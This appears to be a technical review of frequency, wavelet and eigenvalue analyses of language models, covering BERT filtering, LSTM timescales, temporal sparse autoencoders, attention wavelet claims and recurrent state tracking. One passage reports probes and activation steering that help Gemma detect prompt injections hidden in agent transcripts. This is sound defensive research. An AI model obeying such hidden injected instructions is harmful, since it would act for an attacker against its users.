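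GPT-2 seems to use the position parts of its activations, whatever produced the curve. Because an attention score is a product of two activations, Song and Zhong could split it into terms for position, for content, and for mixtures of the two. The position term dominated in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, and the content term dominated in heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position term was largest at the current token for over 80% of positions. If this term also varies smoothly, nearby tokens get high scores too, so smooth position vectors lead to local attention. Song and Zhong decomposed the scores without intervening on the model, so this analysis doesn't test whether the turns of the helix matter. One could test that by replacing the helix with a smooth curve that has fewer turns and seeing whether the predictions get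 worse.

The smoothness appears to come from language. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer with a position table to add numbers written digit by digit, its position similarities were full of abrupt jumps, and the ten slowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the power. In this task, a digit's neighbours often matter less than the digit in the same column of the other number, which is several places away. A version with RoPE had the same jumps, so giving a model smooth waves doesn't guarantee that it will represent position smoothly.

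## Slow and fast signals along a text

The position parts that Song and Zhong isolated are the same for every text, but the rest of an activation depends on the text's content. Some of it changes with every word, and some changes only when the topic does. A frequency filter applied to one neuron's activations along a text can separate the slow changes from the fast ones. Researchers have used such filters to test whether a neuron's slow changes follow the topic while its fast changes follow individual words.

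### Splitting a signal into bands

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which Tamkin and colleagues applied to BERT, compares a neuron's activations x₀, …, x_(N−1) with cosine waves:

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ cos[πk(n + ½)/N]

In the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of a text's activations over N tokens, wave k has a period of 2N/k tokens. The coefficient X₀ is the sum of the activations, so it gives their average, while X₁ measures the difference between the start of the text and its end. The DCT in effect extends the text with its mirror image, so the ends meet without the jump that causes leakage in an ordinary Fourier transform.

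A filter sets some coefficients to zero and then reverses the transform. Suppose a neuron's activations at four tokens are 4, 6, 1 and 3. A low-pass filter that keeps only X₀ and X₁ gives 4.8, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.2, a smooth decline. A high-pass filter that keeps the other two coefficients gives the remainder, −0.8, 2.0, −2.0 and 0.8. A band-pass filter keeps a range in between.

Tamkin and colleagues divided the frequencies into five bands. With the periods recalculated from the formula for 512 tokens, the bands are:

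| Band | Coefficients | Period in tokens | Intended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024, plus the average | Document |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128 to 512 | Paragraph |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31 to 114 | Sentence |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8 to 30 | Clause |
| High | 130–511 | 2 to 8 | Word |

The labels still fit fairly well. A neuron that is active for one sentence and inactive for the next has a period of two sentences, so the middle band suits sentences of about 15 to 57 tokens.

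### Which bands help with which task

Tamkin and colleagues filtered all 768 dimensions of BERT's output and trained a linear probe on the filtered vector at each token. They chose tasks at three scales: a word's part of speech, the purpose of an utterance in a phone conversation (such as an apology), and the topic of a message from one of 20 online newsgroups. In the last two tasks, every token had the label of the whole utterance or message.

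The high band was best for parts of speech, the middle band for utterances, and the low band for topics. The low band did much better than the unfiltered vectors on topics, but every band did worse than them on parts of speech.

They also built the filters into BERT by adding a "prism layer" after the last layer. It divided the neurons into five groups and restricted each group to one frequency band. They then trained the model further on predicting masked words. Compared with a BERT that had the same extra training, topic accuracy rose from 32% to 51% and utterance accuracy from 47% to 54%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. The slowest group alone reached 45% on topics, and the fastest reached 5%, which is chance level. The new model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a block of 100 masked tokens, where only distant text can help.

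*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) uses a finer filter than the five fixed bands. It gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1 and learns these weights together with the probe. On the English newsgroups, the probe got 41.3% of topics right without a filter, 71.2% with the low band, and 72.1% with the learned filter. On parts of speech, the learned filter scored 95.9%, barely above the unfiltered vectors but 5.2 points above the best fixed band. The filter learned for this task favoured high frequencies but kept some low ones.

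They then trained filters for seven tasks in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, using a multilingual version of BERT. The average accuracies were:

| Task | Unfiltered | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Type of name | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Does the answer fit the question? | 62.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentiment of a review | 57.4% | 64.3% |
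| Product category of a review | 27.1% | 37.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 44.1% | 56.3% |

Within each task, the filters for different languages overlapped by 94% to 98%. Filtering hardly helped on the first three tasks, which have a separate label for each word or name. On the last four, which have one label for the whole text, the filters kept mainly low frequencies and accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points.

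### What averaging does by itself

The low band consists of the average over the text and a single half-cycle, so the filtered vectors are nearly the same at every token. The filtered probe therefore predicts the topic from a summary of the whole text, while the unfiltered probe predicts it from one token's vector. Because of this difference, the result does not establish that BERT's neurons represent the topic as a slow signal. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues themselves connect their result to the success of simple averaged embeddings in such tasks.

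Averaging can reveal a topic even if nothing in the signal is slow. For example, a neuron might be active only at the word "orbit", so that its signal is a series of isolated blips. Suppose the word makes up 5% of the tokens in texts about space and 0.5% in other texts. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, a probe that reads one token can be right at most 52% of the time, because the neuron is inactive at most tokens in either kind. Over 500 tokens, the neuron is active about 25 times in a space text and two or three times in any other, so a probe that reads the average is almost never wrong.

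The part-of-speech result has a similar weakness. The high band contains 382 of the 512 frequencies, and the low band contains only two. Two numbers per neuron can't describe 512 separate words, so the widest band has an advantage on any word-level task. Comparing the high band with 382 frequencies chosen at random would show whether the result depends on how high the frequencies are as well as how many there are.

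For topics, the simplest control is to shuffle the order of each text's activations before filtering, which destroys slow changes but keeps the average. If the low-band probe does just as well on shuffled activations, its success doesn't depend on slow changes. A second control is to apply the same filter to static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. If filtering improves the probe as much on these vectors as on BERT's activations, the gain comes from the text's vocabulary rather than BERT's use of context.

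The DCT filter is also two-sided, so its output at one token depends on later tokens. In the four-token example, changing the last activation from 3 to 7 lowers the filtered value at the first token from 4.8 to 4.1. This is less of a problem in BERT, which reads text in both directions. In a model that reads from left to right, the filtered value at a token would include information from later tokens that the model hadn't yet read. A one-sided filter, which averages only the current and earlier tokens, avoids this.

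A neuron's signal may also vary slowly just because the text does. *FreqKV* (2025), a method for compressing the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens, relies on text signals having most of their energy at low frequencies. A neuron that responds only to the current word will still vary slowly if similar words cluster together. Testing whether a network retains information about earlier text therefore requires changing that text.

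### Changing the earlier text

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*) measured the timescales of units in an LSTM that predicts the next word. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that had a comma and "and" in the middle, and replaced the first part of each with unrelated passages from the novel. The original and altered versions had the same words after the "and", so any difference in a unit's activation there came from the earlier text. A unit's timescale was roughly the number of words it took for this difference to fall by half.

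About 70% of the 635 units that Chien and colleagues measured in the second layer had timescales under three words, and only about 13% had timescales over seven words. The first layer lost earlier context faster than the second. An LSTM that reads one character at a time also had a small minority of slow units, the slowest with a timescale of 50 characters. The timescales were similar when the researchers used Wikipedia text (a correlation of 0.82 with the original timescales) or split sentences at the fifteenth word instead (0.83).

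But when a full stop separated the two parts, most units immediately lost nearly all trace of the earlier text. A unit's memory therefore depends on sentence structure as well as the number of words, and a filter with fixed periods can't capture the effect of sentence structure.

In another test, Chien and colleagues shuffled the words of the first part instead of replacing them. Most units had similar timescales in both tests, but some of the slowest differed for longer when the words were replaced. Chien and colleagues suggest that these units depend on coherent text. A simpler possibility is that they store which words have occurred, regardless of order, since shuffled text contains the same words as the original.

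Chien and colleagues then removed two groups of slow units and measured the probability the LSTM assigned to the correct next word. The nine "controller" units had strong connections to one another and to the gates that determine what the network keeps. The ten "integrator" units had some of the longest timescales but more typical connections. For comparison, they also removed equal numbers of random units from the same layer.

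Removing the controllers did much more damage than removing random units. Removing the integrators did less damage than removing random units, except at the last word of a sentence, where it did more, by about a third of a standard deviation across batches of text. This fits the idea that integrators collect information over a sentence, but the effect is small. The controllers' larger effect may reflect their strong connections more than their slowness. A smaller LSTM and a GRU, another recurrent design, also had only a few slow units, but those units didn't have more strong connections than the others.

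### How long features persist

More recent work measures the timescales of features instead of single neurons. Features are the dictionary vectors that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, and it reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Standard SAEs treat every token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are statistically independent of those at every other token.

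Language model activations don't fit that assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. Some of that would happen by chance, because 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of random vectors in a space the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The activations also took up more dimensions as a text went on. The number of dimensions hardly changed in the null model, which was artificial data with statistics that stay the same along the text.

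Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence for each feature separately. They took every token at which a feature was active and recorded how far the residual stream pointed in that feature's direction τ tokens later:

R(τ) = (average τ tokens later − overall average) / (average when active − overall average)

A value of 1 means the signal is as strong as when the feature was active, and 0 means it has returned to its usual level. The control text joins sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the common subject.

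In both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, persistence fell roughly as a power of τ. The exponent was about 0.32 in ordinary documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in the control. At these rates, persistence at 64 tokens is 26% of its value at one token in ordinary documents and 2% to 3% in the control. A power law has no preferred period, so the frequency spectrum of such a signal would slope smoothly without a spike.

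The control shows that persistence depends on the document and not just on the sentence. It can't show whether the model carries the information forward or gets it again from new words on the same subject, because joining unrelated sentences removes both sources of persistence. Measuring the persistence of static word vectors in the same documents would help to separate the two.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier features help reconstruct later activations. Adding the features from the previous token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of a standard SAE's error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. Features from unrelated text gave no improvement. The effect is small, probably because each activation already contains most of what the model has kept from earlier tokens.

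### Building time into the features

Several new kinds of autoencoder use this persistence. The one in *Priors in Time* splits each activation into a part that an attention layer predicts from earlier tokens and a sparse part for whatever is new. To check the split, Lubana and colleagues took a Fourier transform of Gemma's activations along the text and divided it into slow and fast halves of equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predicted part scored 0.75 against the slow half and 0.18 against the fast half. Standard sparse autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow half and 0.54 against the fast half.

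The predicted part is a weighted average of earlier tokens, so we should expect it to change slowly. Averaging could also explain the result of a test on 50 short stories, in which the predicted parts of two tokens were more alike if both tokens came from the same event. Tokens in one event are close together, so any running average would have similar values at them. A plain running average of the activations would be a good baseline for both results.

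Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserved a fifth of the features for information that changes slowly along the text. During training, a contrastive loss made these features similar at neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts. On Gemma, the largest jumps in these features from one token to the next were about a third smaller than those of the corresponding features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In one multiple-choice biology question, some features rose and fell with each answer option, a real rhythm that came from the layout of the text.

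The training rewarded smoothness, so probes for other properties are a better test of the slow features. These features helped probes to identify a question's subject and which question a token came from. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, the scores for these two tasks fell by 0.07 and 0.10, so the contrast with other texts also contributes. The division into slow and fast features may not be reliable, though. When Luo and colleagues trained the same design on Pythia, the supposedly slow features changed more abruptly than the fast ones.

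Luo and colleagues let training choose a timescale for each feature instead. Their Persistent SAE gives every feature a state h, which it updates from the feature's new activation a:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

This is a one-sided low-pass filter, and a larger λ makes it slower. The learned λ is small for most features, and even the slow ones seem to have fairly short memories. Among the slow features the paper lists as examples, the largest λ is 0.918 in Gemma and 0.703 in Pythia, so a state loses half its value in about eight tokens in Gemma and two in Pythia.

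The filter also explains why the slow features are smooth. On Bhalla's measure, where lower is smoother, their states scored 0.03 in Gemma, but the activations that feed into those states scored 0.26, compared with about 0.14 for features of standard SAEs. The slow features are therefore running averages of jumpy activations. They tend to be active at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features tend to be active at nouns.

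The slow states contain useful information. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Choosing the features with the largest λ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels, and much better than choosing them at random. This test uses no later tokens, but the slow states still benefit from averaging over more text. Giving the fast features an equally long running average would show how much of the advantage comes from the features themselves.

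In a second test, Gemma read transcripts of another model's work, some of which contained prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page). Luo and colleagues trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and tested them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on slow features kept more of their accuracy than the others. Lingering states can hardly explain this, because with a λ of 0.918 less than 2% of a state is left after 50 tokens. The features must mostly have become active again, which is one of two causes Luo and colleagues suggest. Pushing Gemma's activations in a direction built from the slow features also made it more likely to report an injection.

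*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) went furthest and trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. The paper describes the average as a low-pass filter, which is the same as keeping only X₀. In one example, the chatbot wrongly stated that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when it is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, whereas the standard SAE's features covered only digits and arithmetic.

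This example was hand-picked, but the larger tests are consistent with it. A language model judged which of two lists of features described a turn more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of the comparisons that included it. The turn-averaged list identified the right turn among ten candidates only 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the best list from a standard SAE. Averaging removes the specific words that make a text easy to recognize.

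Der and colleagues averaged partly because features for concepts often don't vary smoothly. In standard SAEs, they commonly saw such features activate at scattered positions across a text, like the imaginary neuron for "orbit".

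## Wavelet analysis of attention patterns

A feature that is active at a few scattered words is hard to describe with waves that run the whole length of a text. A frequency spectrum gives the power of each wave but doesn't show where in the text the feature is active. A wavelet transform instead compares the signal with a short wave, called a wavelet, that is moved to different positions and stretched to different lengths, so each result describes the signal at a particular position and scale.

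The simplest version uses the Haar wavelet. In the form given by Kiruluta, Burity and Williams (2025), in *Learnable Multi-Scale Wavelet Transformer*, it replaces each pair of neighbouring values x and y with a scaled average and a scaled difference:

a = (x + y)/√2 and d = (x − y)/√2

It then does the same to the averages, and so on. If a signal has the values 5, 5, 2 and 6 at four tokens, the steps are:

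| Step | Averages | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens | 7.07, 5.66 | 0, −2.83 |
| Pair of averages | 9 | 1 |

The transform consists of the last average and all the differences: 9, 1, 0 and −2.83. The 9 reflects the overall level, and the 1 shows that the first half is slightly higher than the second. The 0 and −2.83 show that all the change between neighbours is in the second pair. If we swap the halves to get 2, 6, 5, 5, the 0 and −2.83 trade places. The Fourier power spectrum stays the same, because the swap is a shift by two places.

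A wavelet transform is good at locating a brief rhythm but poor at identifying its exact period, because its frequency resolution is coarse. In a text of 512 tokens, the Fourier transform separates 256 frequencies above zero, while the Haar transform has only nine scales, each covering roughly a factor of two in period. Periods of 9 and 15 tokens, for example, fall in the same scale.

### The case for wavelet-like heads

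Ruscio and Silvestri (*Beyond Position*, 2024) treated a head's attention weights over the tokens of a text as a signal and analysed it with Fourier and wavelet transforms. They concluded that heads in models with RoPE develop wavelet-like properties. In their account, RoPE's fixed frequencies force a compromise between precise positions and long-range connections, and heads compensate by specializing in different scales.

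Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) published a revised version with new measurements on 500 Wikipedia sequences. The main comparison covers seven models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Pythia with 12 billion. In the largest Pythia, 60% to 80% of the power was in the lowest quarter of the frequencies, which have periods of eight tokens or more. The middle half had 15% to 25%, and the highest quarter had 5% to 15%. These shares varied between heads.

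Ruscio and colleagues also transformed the attention weights with the Daubechies-2 wavelet, a smoother relative of Haar, and recovered them from the coefficients with relative errors of about 0.00003 to 0.00012. They then compared each head's entropy over positions with its entropy over frequencies. Entropy is low when a few values dominate and high when all are similar. Heads with low entropy over positions tended to have high entropy over frequencies, which they took as a sign that the models had learned to handle the uncertainty principle, the trade-off between locating a signal precisely and determining its frequency precisely.

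The last measure was scale sensitivity. They shortened each text to half its tokens and compared the wavelet coefficients before and after, with 0 meaning that the coefficients matched:

| Model | Position encoding | Scale sensitivity | Correlation of the entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | RoPE | 0.038 | −0.50 |
| GPT-2 | Learned table | 0.141 | −0.67 |
| BERT | Learned table | 0.507 | −0.61 |
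| Flan-T5-base | Learned, by distance | 0.627 | −0.79 |

Ruscio and colleagues concluded that RoPE is uniquely good at producing patterns that survive a change of length.

### What follows from the definitions

Most of this evidence would look the same if the heads had learned nothing like a wavelet. The objections below follow from the definitions of the transforms and of attention, so they require no new experiments.

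The near-perfect reconstruction is the easiest result to explain, because every orthogonal wavelet transform, including Daubechies-2, can be reversed. In the Haar example, (a + d)/√2 and (a − d)/√2 return the original x and y, whatever they were. The transform would recover random numbers just as well, and errors as small as those in the revised version can come from rounding in low-precision arithmetic. The 2024 version reported errors of 0.014 to 0.031 that were mostly smaller in larger models, and called this perhaps the strongest evidence of all. An orthogonal transform can't cause errors that large, so they must have come from some other step in the calculation.

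The uncertainty principle also holds for every signal, so a model doesn't have to learn to satisfy it. For N numbers, the entropy of the squared values and the entropy of the power spectrum add up to at least ln N. This bound alone doesn't make the two entropies negatively correlated across heads, but they will be if heads differ mainly in how widely they spread their attention.

Three attention rows over eight tokens show why. An attention row is the set of weights that one token gives to the others, and it always sums to one:

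| Attention | Power at periods of 8 tokens or more | Entropy over positions | Entropy over frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 38% | 0 | 2.08 |
| Even over four neighbours | 93% | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Even over all eight | 100% | 2.08 | 0 |

The first column includes the constant (zero-frequency) part. A single spike has equal power in all eight bins, while a uniform row has power only in bin 0. Between these extremes, one entropy falls as the other rises. None of these rows involves wavelets.

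The same table explains the large share of low frequencies. The value in bin 0 is always 1 because the attention weights sum to one, and no other bin can exceed it because the weights are never negative. If a head divides its attention evenly among m of N tokens, bin 0 alone holds m/N of the power, wherever those tokens are. A high share of low frequencies therefore mainly shows that attention is spread out, although clustering also raises the share.

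An attention row also can't be a wavelet. A wavelet must average to zero, so it responds to changes but not to a constant level. Attention weights are never negative, so a head computes a weighted average, like the a in the Haar formula. Later layers could subtract one head's output from another's to get a difference like d, but we can't tell from the attention weights alone whether they do.

The problem the heads are supposed to solve is also doubtful. RoPE already gives every head a wide range of frequencies, although the revised version describes it as having a single fixed frequency scale.

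The change between versions is another reason for caution. In 2024, the correlations between the entropies were positive, from 0.225 to 0.657, and Ruscio and Silvestri said that this matched the uncertainty principle. In the revised version, the correlations are all negative, and Ruscio and Silvestri again treat them as support.

### Different encodings, different models

The scale sensitivities don't follow from the definitions, so the difference between 0.038 and 0.627 needs an explanation. RoPE is one candidate, but other differences between the models could also explain it. Llama-3.2-3B is more than ten times as large as the other three models in the table, BERT attends to text in both directions, T5 has a separate encoder and decoder, and all four had different training data.

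The two models closest in size show the opposite pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.141 for GPT-2 and 0.162 for Pythia-160M, which uses RoPE. The study lists GPT-2 as having no position encoding, but it has learned position embeddings. Among the Pythia models, which share a design and training data, sensitivity was 0.14 to 0.16 in the three smallest and 0.06 to 0.10 in the five larger ones, so size may account for part of the gap between Llama and the other models.

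Heads that attend almost entirely to the opening token could also lower the score. That token comes first in a text of any length, so their attention weights would hardly change when the text is shortened. Removing these heads from the comparison would be a simple way to test this.

### What survives

The best evidence in the study comes from following one Pythia model through training, since the architecture and the test stay fixed:

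| Training step | Power in low frequencies | Entropy over frequencies | Scale sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 2.28 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 54% | 3.17 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 43% | 3.52 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 49% | 3.38 | 0.74 |
| 143,000 | 60% | 3.01 | 0.74 |

The untrained network at step 0 has more low-frequency power than the finished model, so training didn't create the dominance of low frequencies. It sharply reduced the low-frequency share in the first 1,000 steps and then partly restored it. Ruscio and colleagues call these an exploratory phase and a specialization phase. A plainer reading is that heads first spread their attention widely, many soon learn to focus on a few tokens, and some later broaden again. Measuring the entropy of attention over positions at each step would show whether this is right.

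Scale sensitivity rose during training, so the model's attention became less stable when the length changed. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge this, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that models learn to be scale-invariant. The numbers are also in doubt, because the model scores 0.74 at the end of training, whereas none of the eight Pythia models in the comparison by size scores above 0.162.

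The finding that heads vary also holds up, since within each model they differed widely in how concentrated their spectra were. This supports the claim that some heads attend broadly and others narrowly, which is much weaker than the claim that they divide the scales among themselves as a set of wavelets would.

A controlled test would train copies of one transformer on the same data, changing only the position encoding, with several random initializations for each encoding. It would take every measurement before training as well, because some patterns related to position are present before training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) reports that nearby embeddings resemble one another even in randomly initialized transformers with no position encoding.

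The test should also compare each attention row with shuffled copies of itself, which have the same weights in a different order. For the row that covers four neighbouring tokens, shuffled copies have on average 64% of their power at periods of eight tokens or more, compared with 93% for the original, and only this difference reflects the positions of the weights.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) ranks each head on a spectral measure against the other heads in the same model, which removes differences in overall level between models. Its main significance test treats each model as one observation. Heads that attend to the previous token typically ranked in the top fifth of their model under RoPE. They ranked in the bottom quarter under learned position tables and under ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores according to distance. These heads ranked higher in every RoPE model than in any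 of the others (p = 0.029), but the study used existing models that differ in more than their position encoding.

### Morlet wavelets

A Morlet wavelet is a wave that fades out on both sides, such as

ψ(t) = cos(ωt) × e^(−t²/2σ²)

Here ω sets the wavelet's frequency and σ its width. Sliding the wavelet along a signal at many scales gives a scalogram, a map of power by position and scale. *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields* (Zeris, 2026) computes scalograms for small six-layer transformers that predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The signal was each token's attention, averaged over heads and arranged by distance. Power was concentrated at scales of up to 7 characters in the first two layers and shifted towards 20 or more in the last two.

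Zeris then ran PCA, known in fluid mechanics as proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), on the attention patterns. In the second and final layers, the first component faded steadily with distance and the later ones oscillated. Smooth data produce much the same components even when they contain no rhythm. The paper compares an ordinary model with modified ones but includes no untrained network, and it leaves a test with randomised phases to future work. The shift towards coarser scales might therefore mean only that later layers spread their attention more widely.

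Some of the details also conflict. Zeris reports dominant scales of 3, 7, 15 and 31 characters and treats their match with filter lengths from an earlier paper as strong validation, but the listed scales don't include 7, 15 or 31. The appendix measures attention distance towards later tokens, but a left-to-right model doesn't attend to later tokens. The share of variance explained by the first component is over 60% in one passage and 6% to 9% in others.

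### Wavelets built into a model

All of this work looks for wavelets in models that weren't designed to use them. Other researchers build wavelets into their models, where finding wavelet structure is as unsurprising as finding RoPE's frequencies in a model that uses RoPE.

Kiruluta and colleagues replaced attention with a Haar transform whose four trainable coefficients start near ±1/√2. Its computation grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas that of ordinary attention grows quadratically. They report competitive results on English-to-German translation. The earlier FNet replaced attention with a fixed Fourier transform. *Wavelet GPT* (2024) keeps attention and adds Haar averages to the embeddings between layers, using only current and earlier tokens. Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context*, used wavelets to encode positions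 in texts longer than those seen in training.

The learned settings of a built-in wavelet can be informative if the design leaves them free. *Beyond Sinusoids* (Zeris, 2026) used a position encoding with 128 Morlet wavelets, which had trainable frequencies and widths and would become ordinary sinusoids at infinite width. All 128 ended exactly at the design's limit on the product of frequency and width, so their final values reflect the limit more than the text. In *Energy-Gated Attention and Wavelet Positional Encoding* (Zeris, 2026), components with a fixed spectral structure did consistently worse than unconstrained ones.

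A built-in filter can also leak the characters a model is supposed to predict. *FourierQK* (Zeris, 2026) applied Fourier filters to the queries and keys along the text before computing attention. With four learned frequencies, the loss on unseen Shakespeare fell from 1.474 to 0.309. But the filter is symmetric, so it mixes information from later characters into each query and key. The mask that stops a token from attending to later ones can't remove this information.

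To check for such leakage, Zeris shuffled the test text. A model that simply reads off the next character should do well even on shuffled text, so a large rise in loss seemed reassuring, and for the four-frequency model it was 3.58. In an October follow-up, also called *FourierQK*, Zeris (2026) corrected a scaling error and got these results:

| Filter | Loss | Typical probability of the right character | Rise when shuffled |
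|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.472 | 23% | 5.80 |
| Morlet, earlier characters only | 1.487 | 23% | 5.48 |
| Fourier, one frequency | 0.326 | 72% | 4.17 |
| Fourier, four frequencies | 0.019 | 98% | 0.38 |

Zeris now classes the four-frequency model as severely leaky and recommends the method only for models that read in both directions. The follow-up still classes the single-frequency model as clean because of its large rise. This is doubtful because the model's filter also includes later characters, and no filter limited to earlier characters improved on ordinary attention. Partial information about later characters may help mainly when combined with knowledge of English spelling, which is useless on shuffled text. A more direct test is to change only the later characters and see whether the predictions before them change.

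The four frequencies in the first paper settled at periods of 49, 27, 10 and 6 characters. Zeris compared these periods to the scales of a wavelet transform and, more tentatively, to speeches, exchanges, phrases and groups of words. In a model that has access to later characters, they may simply be the periods that carry the most information about the next character.

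## Eigenvalues and rhythms in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks filter their input even when nobody has built a filter into them, because they compute each new state from the previous one. In the simplest case the update is linear:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the state, and A and B are matrices of weights. If one input arrives and nothing follows it, each further step multiplies the state by A. Along an eigenvector of A, this just multiplies the state by the eigenvalue λ. If λ is a complex number of size r and angle θ, then after t steps the factor is

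λᵗ = rᵗ (cos θt + i sin θt)

In a matrix of real numbers, complex eigenvalues come in pairs with the same magnitude r and angles θ and −θ. Each pair rotates the state in a plane, so the state oscillates with a period of 2π/θ steps while its size changes by a factor of r per step.

| Eigenvalue | Size | Angle | Effect of one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0° | Fades by half every 6.6 steps |
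| −0.9 | 0.9 | 180° | Changes sign at every step as it fades |
| 0.73 ± 0.53i | 0.9 | 36° | Repeats every 10 steps, with 35% left after one cycle |
| −0.5 ± 0.87i | 1 | 120° | Repeats every 3 steps and never fades |

The eigenvalues of a linear recurrent network predict which frequencies it amplifies. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ = re^(iθ), where r < 1, the network scales the amplitude of a steady input wave of frequency ω by 1/|1 − λe^(−iω)|. This factor is largest at ω = θ, where it equals 1/(1 − r), or 10 for r = 0.9 and 100 for r = 0.99. White noise input therefore produces activity with a spectral peak near θ, even in an untrained network.

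Whether an oscillation affects the output also depends on the connections. For a single input with weights b and an output that reads the state with weights c, the response after t steps is

y(t) = Σₖ (c·vₖ)(wₖ·b) λₖᵗ

The factor wₖ·b measures how strongly the input excites eigenvector vₖ, and c·vₖ measures how strongly vₖ contributes to the output. If either is zero, the oscillation does not affect the output.

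In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), Orvieto, Smith and colleagues built a layer of this kind, the linear recurrent unit. It uses a diagonal matrix of complex eigenvalues, with the nonlinear steps placed between layers. Removing the nonlinearity from an ordinary recurrent layer had raised accuracy on images presented as sequences from 69.9% to 72.2%. They also found that the eigenvalues at the start of training determined whether a network could learn long-range tasks.

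Designers often choose the initial eigenvalues. One common scheme for state-space models, a family of similar linear layers, gives every eigenvalue the same decay and spaces the frequencies evenly. Oscillatory state-space models start from the equation of an oscillating spring. Oscillations in either kind of model are therefore unsurprising.

### Parity and counting by rotation

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a solution that needs only one number as its state, starting at 0:

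- if the bit is 1, h(t) = −h(t−1) + 1
- if the bit is 0, h(t) = h(t−1)

The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1. Each 1 multiplies the old state by −1, which is half a turn. An eigenvalue of −0.9 would also flip the state, but after 100 ones the gap between the odd and even states would shrink to 0.003% of its original size.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a finite-precision network of linear recurrent layers can compute parity at any length only if some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or complex for some input. If every eigenvalue is zero or positive, a long run of ones makes the state settle or grow steadily, whereas parity keeps alternating. The simplest solution is an eigenvalue of −1, but an eigenvalue of i, which rotates the state by a quarter turn, could also work. The network would count modulo 4, and the output could separate odd counts from even ones.

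Mamba, a linear recurrent design for language models, originally allowed only eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range down to −1 by replacing each eigenvalue s with 2s − 1. They trained models on parity with up to 40 bits and tested them on up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's best score rose from 0 to 1. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, improved from 0.017 to 1. Little else changed, so this is unusually clean evidence that the eigenvalues matter.

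A negative eigenvalue isn't enough to compute parity if the matrix is the same for every input. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) discusses S4D, an older state-space model that fails at parity for this reason. With an eigenvalue of −1 at every step, zeros flip the state's sign too. The bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 then give the states 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, and their magnitude grows without limit if the pattern continues.

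Counting modulo 3 needs three states, and a rotation by 120° provides them. Each 1 in the input moves the state from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.87), then to (−0.5, −0.87), then back to the start. A single layer with real eigenvalues can at best alternate between two states on a long run of ones. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in one step's matrix or in a product of several. Powers of two are an exception because stacked layers with real eigenvalues can work like the digits of a binary counter.

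A network could also keep three numbers, one of them marked, and move the mark one place for each 1. The matrix that moves the mark is a shift on a cycle of three, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. They show the same three-step cycle as a rotation, though the shift doesn't look like one. In these small linear models, the eigenvalues describe the whole mechanism except the connections to the input and output. A recurrent network that adds modulo 113 could work the same way, with one rotation for each of its frequencies.

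### When each token sets the angle

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, built this idea into a language model. Mamba-3 computes a rotation angle from each token, so it can turn the state by 180° for a 1 and leave it alone for a 0. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, describe each rotating pair of numbers as a spring with friction:

ẍ + 2aẋ + (a² + ν²)x = 0

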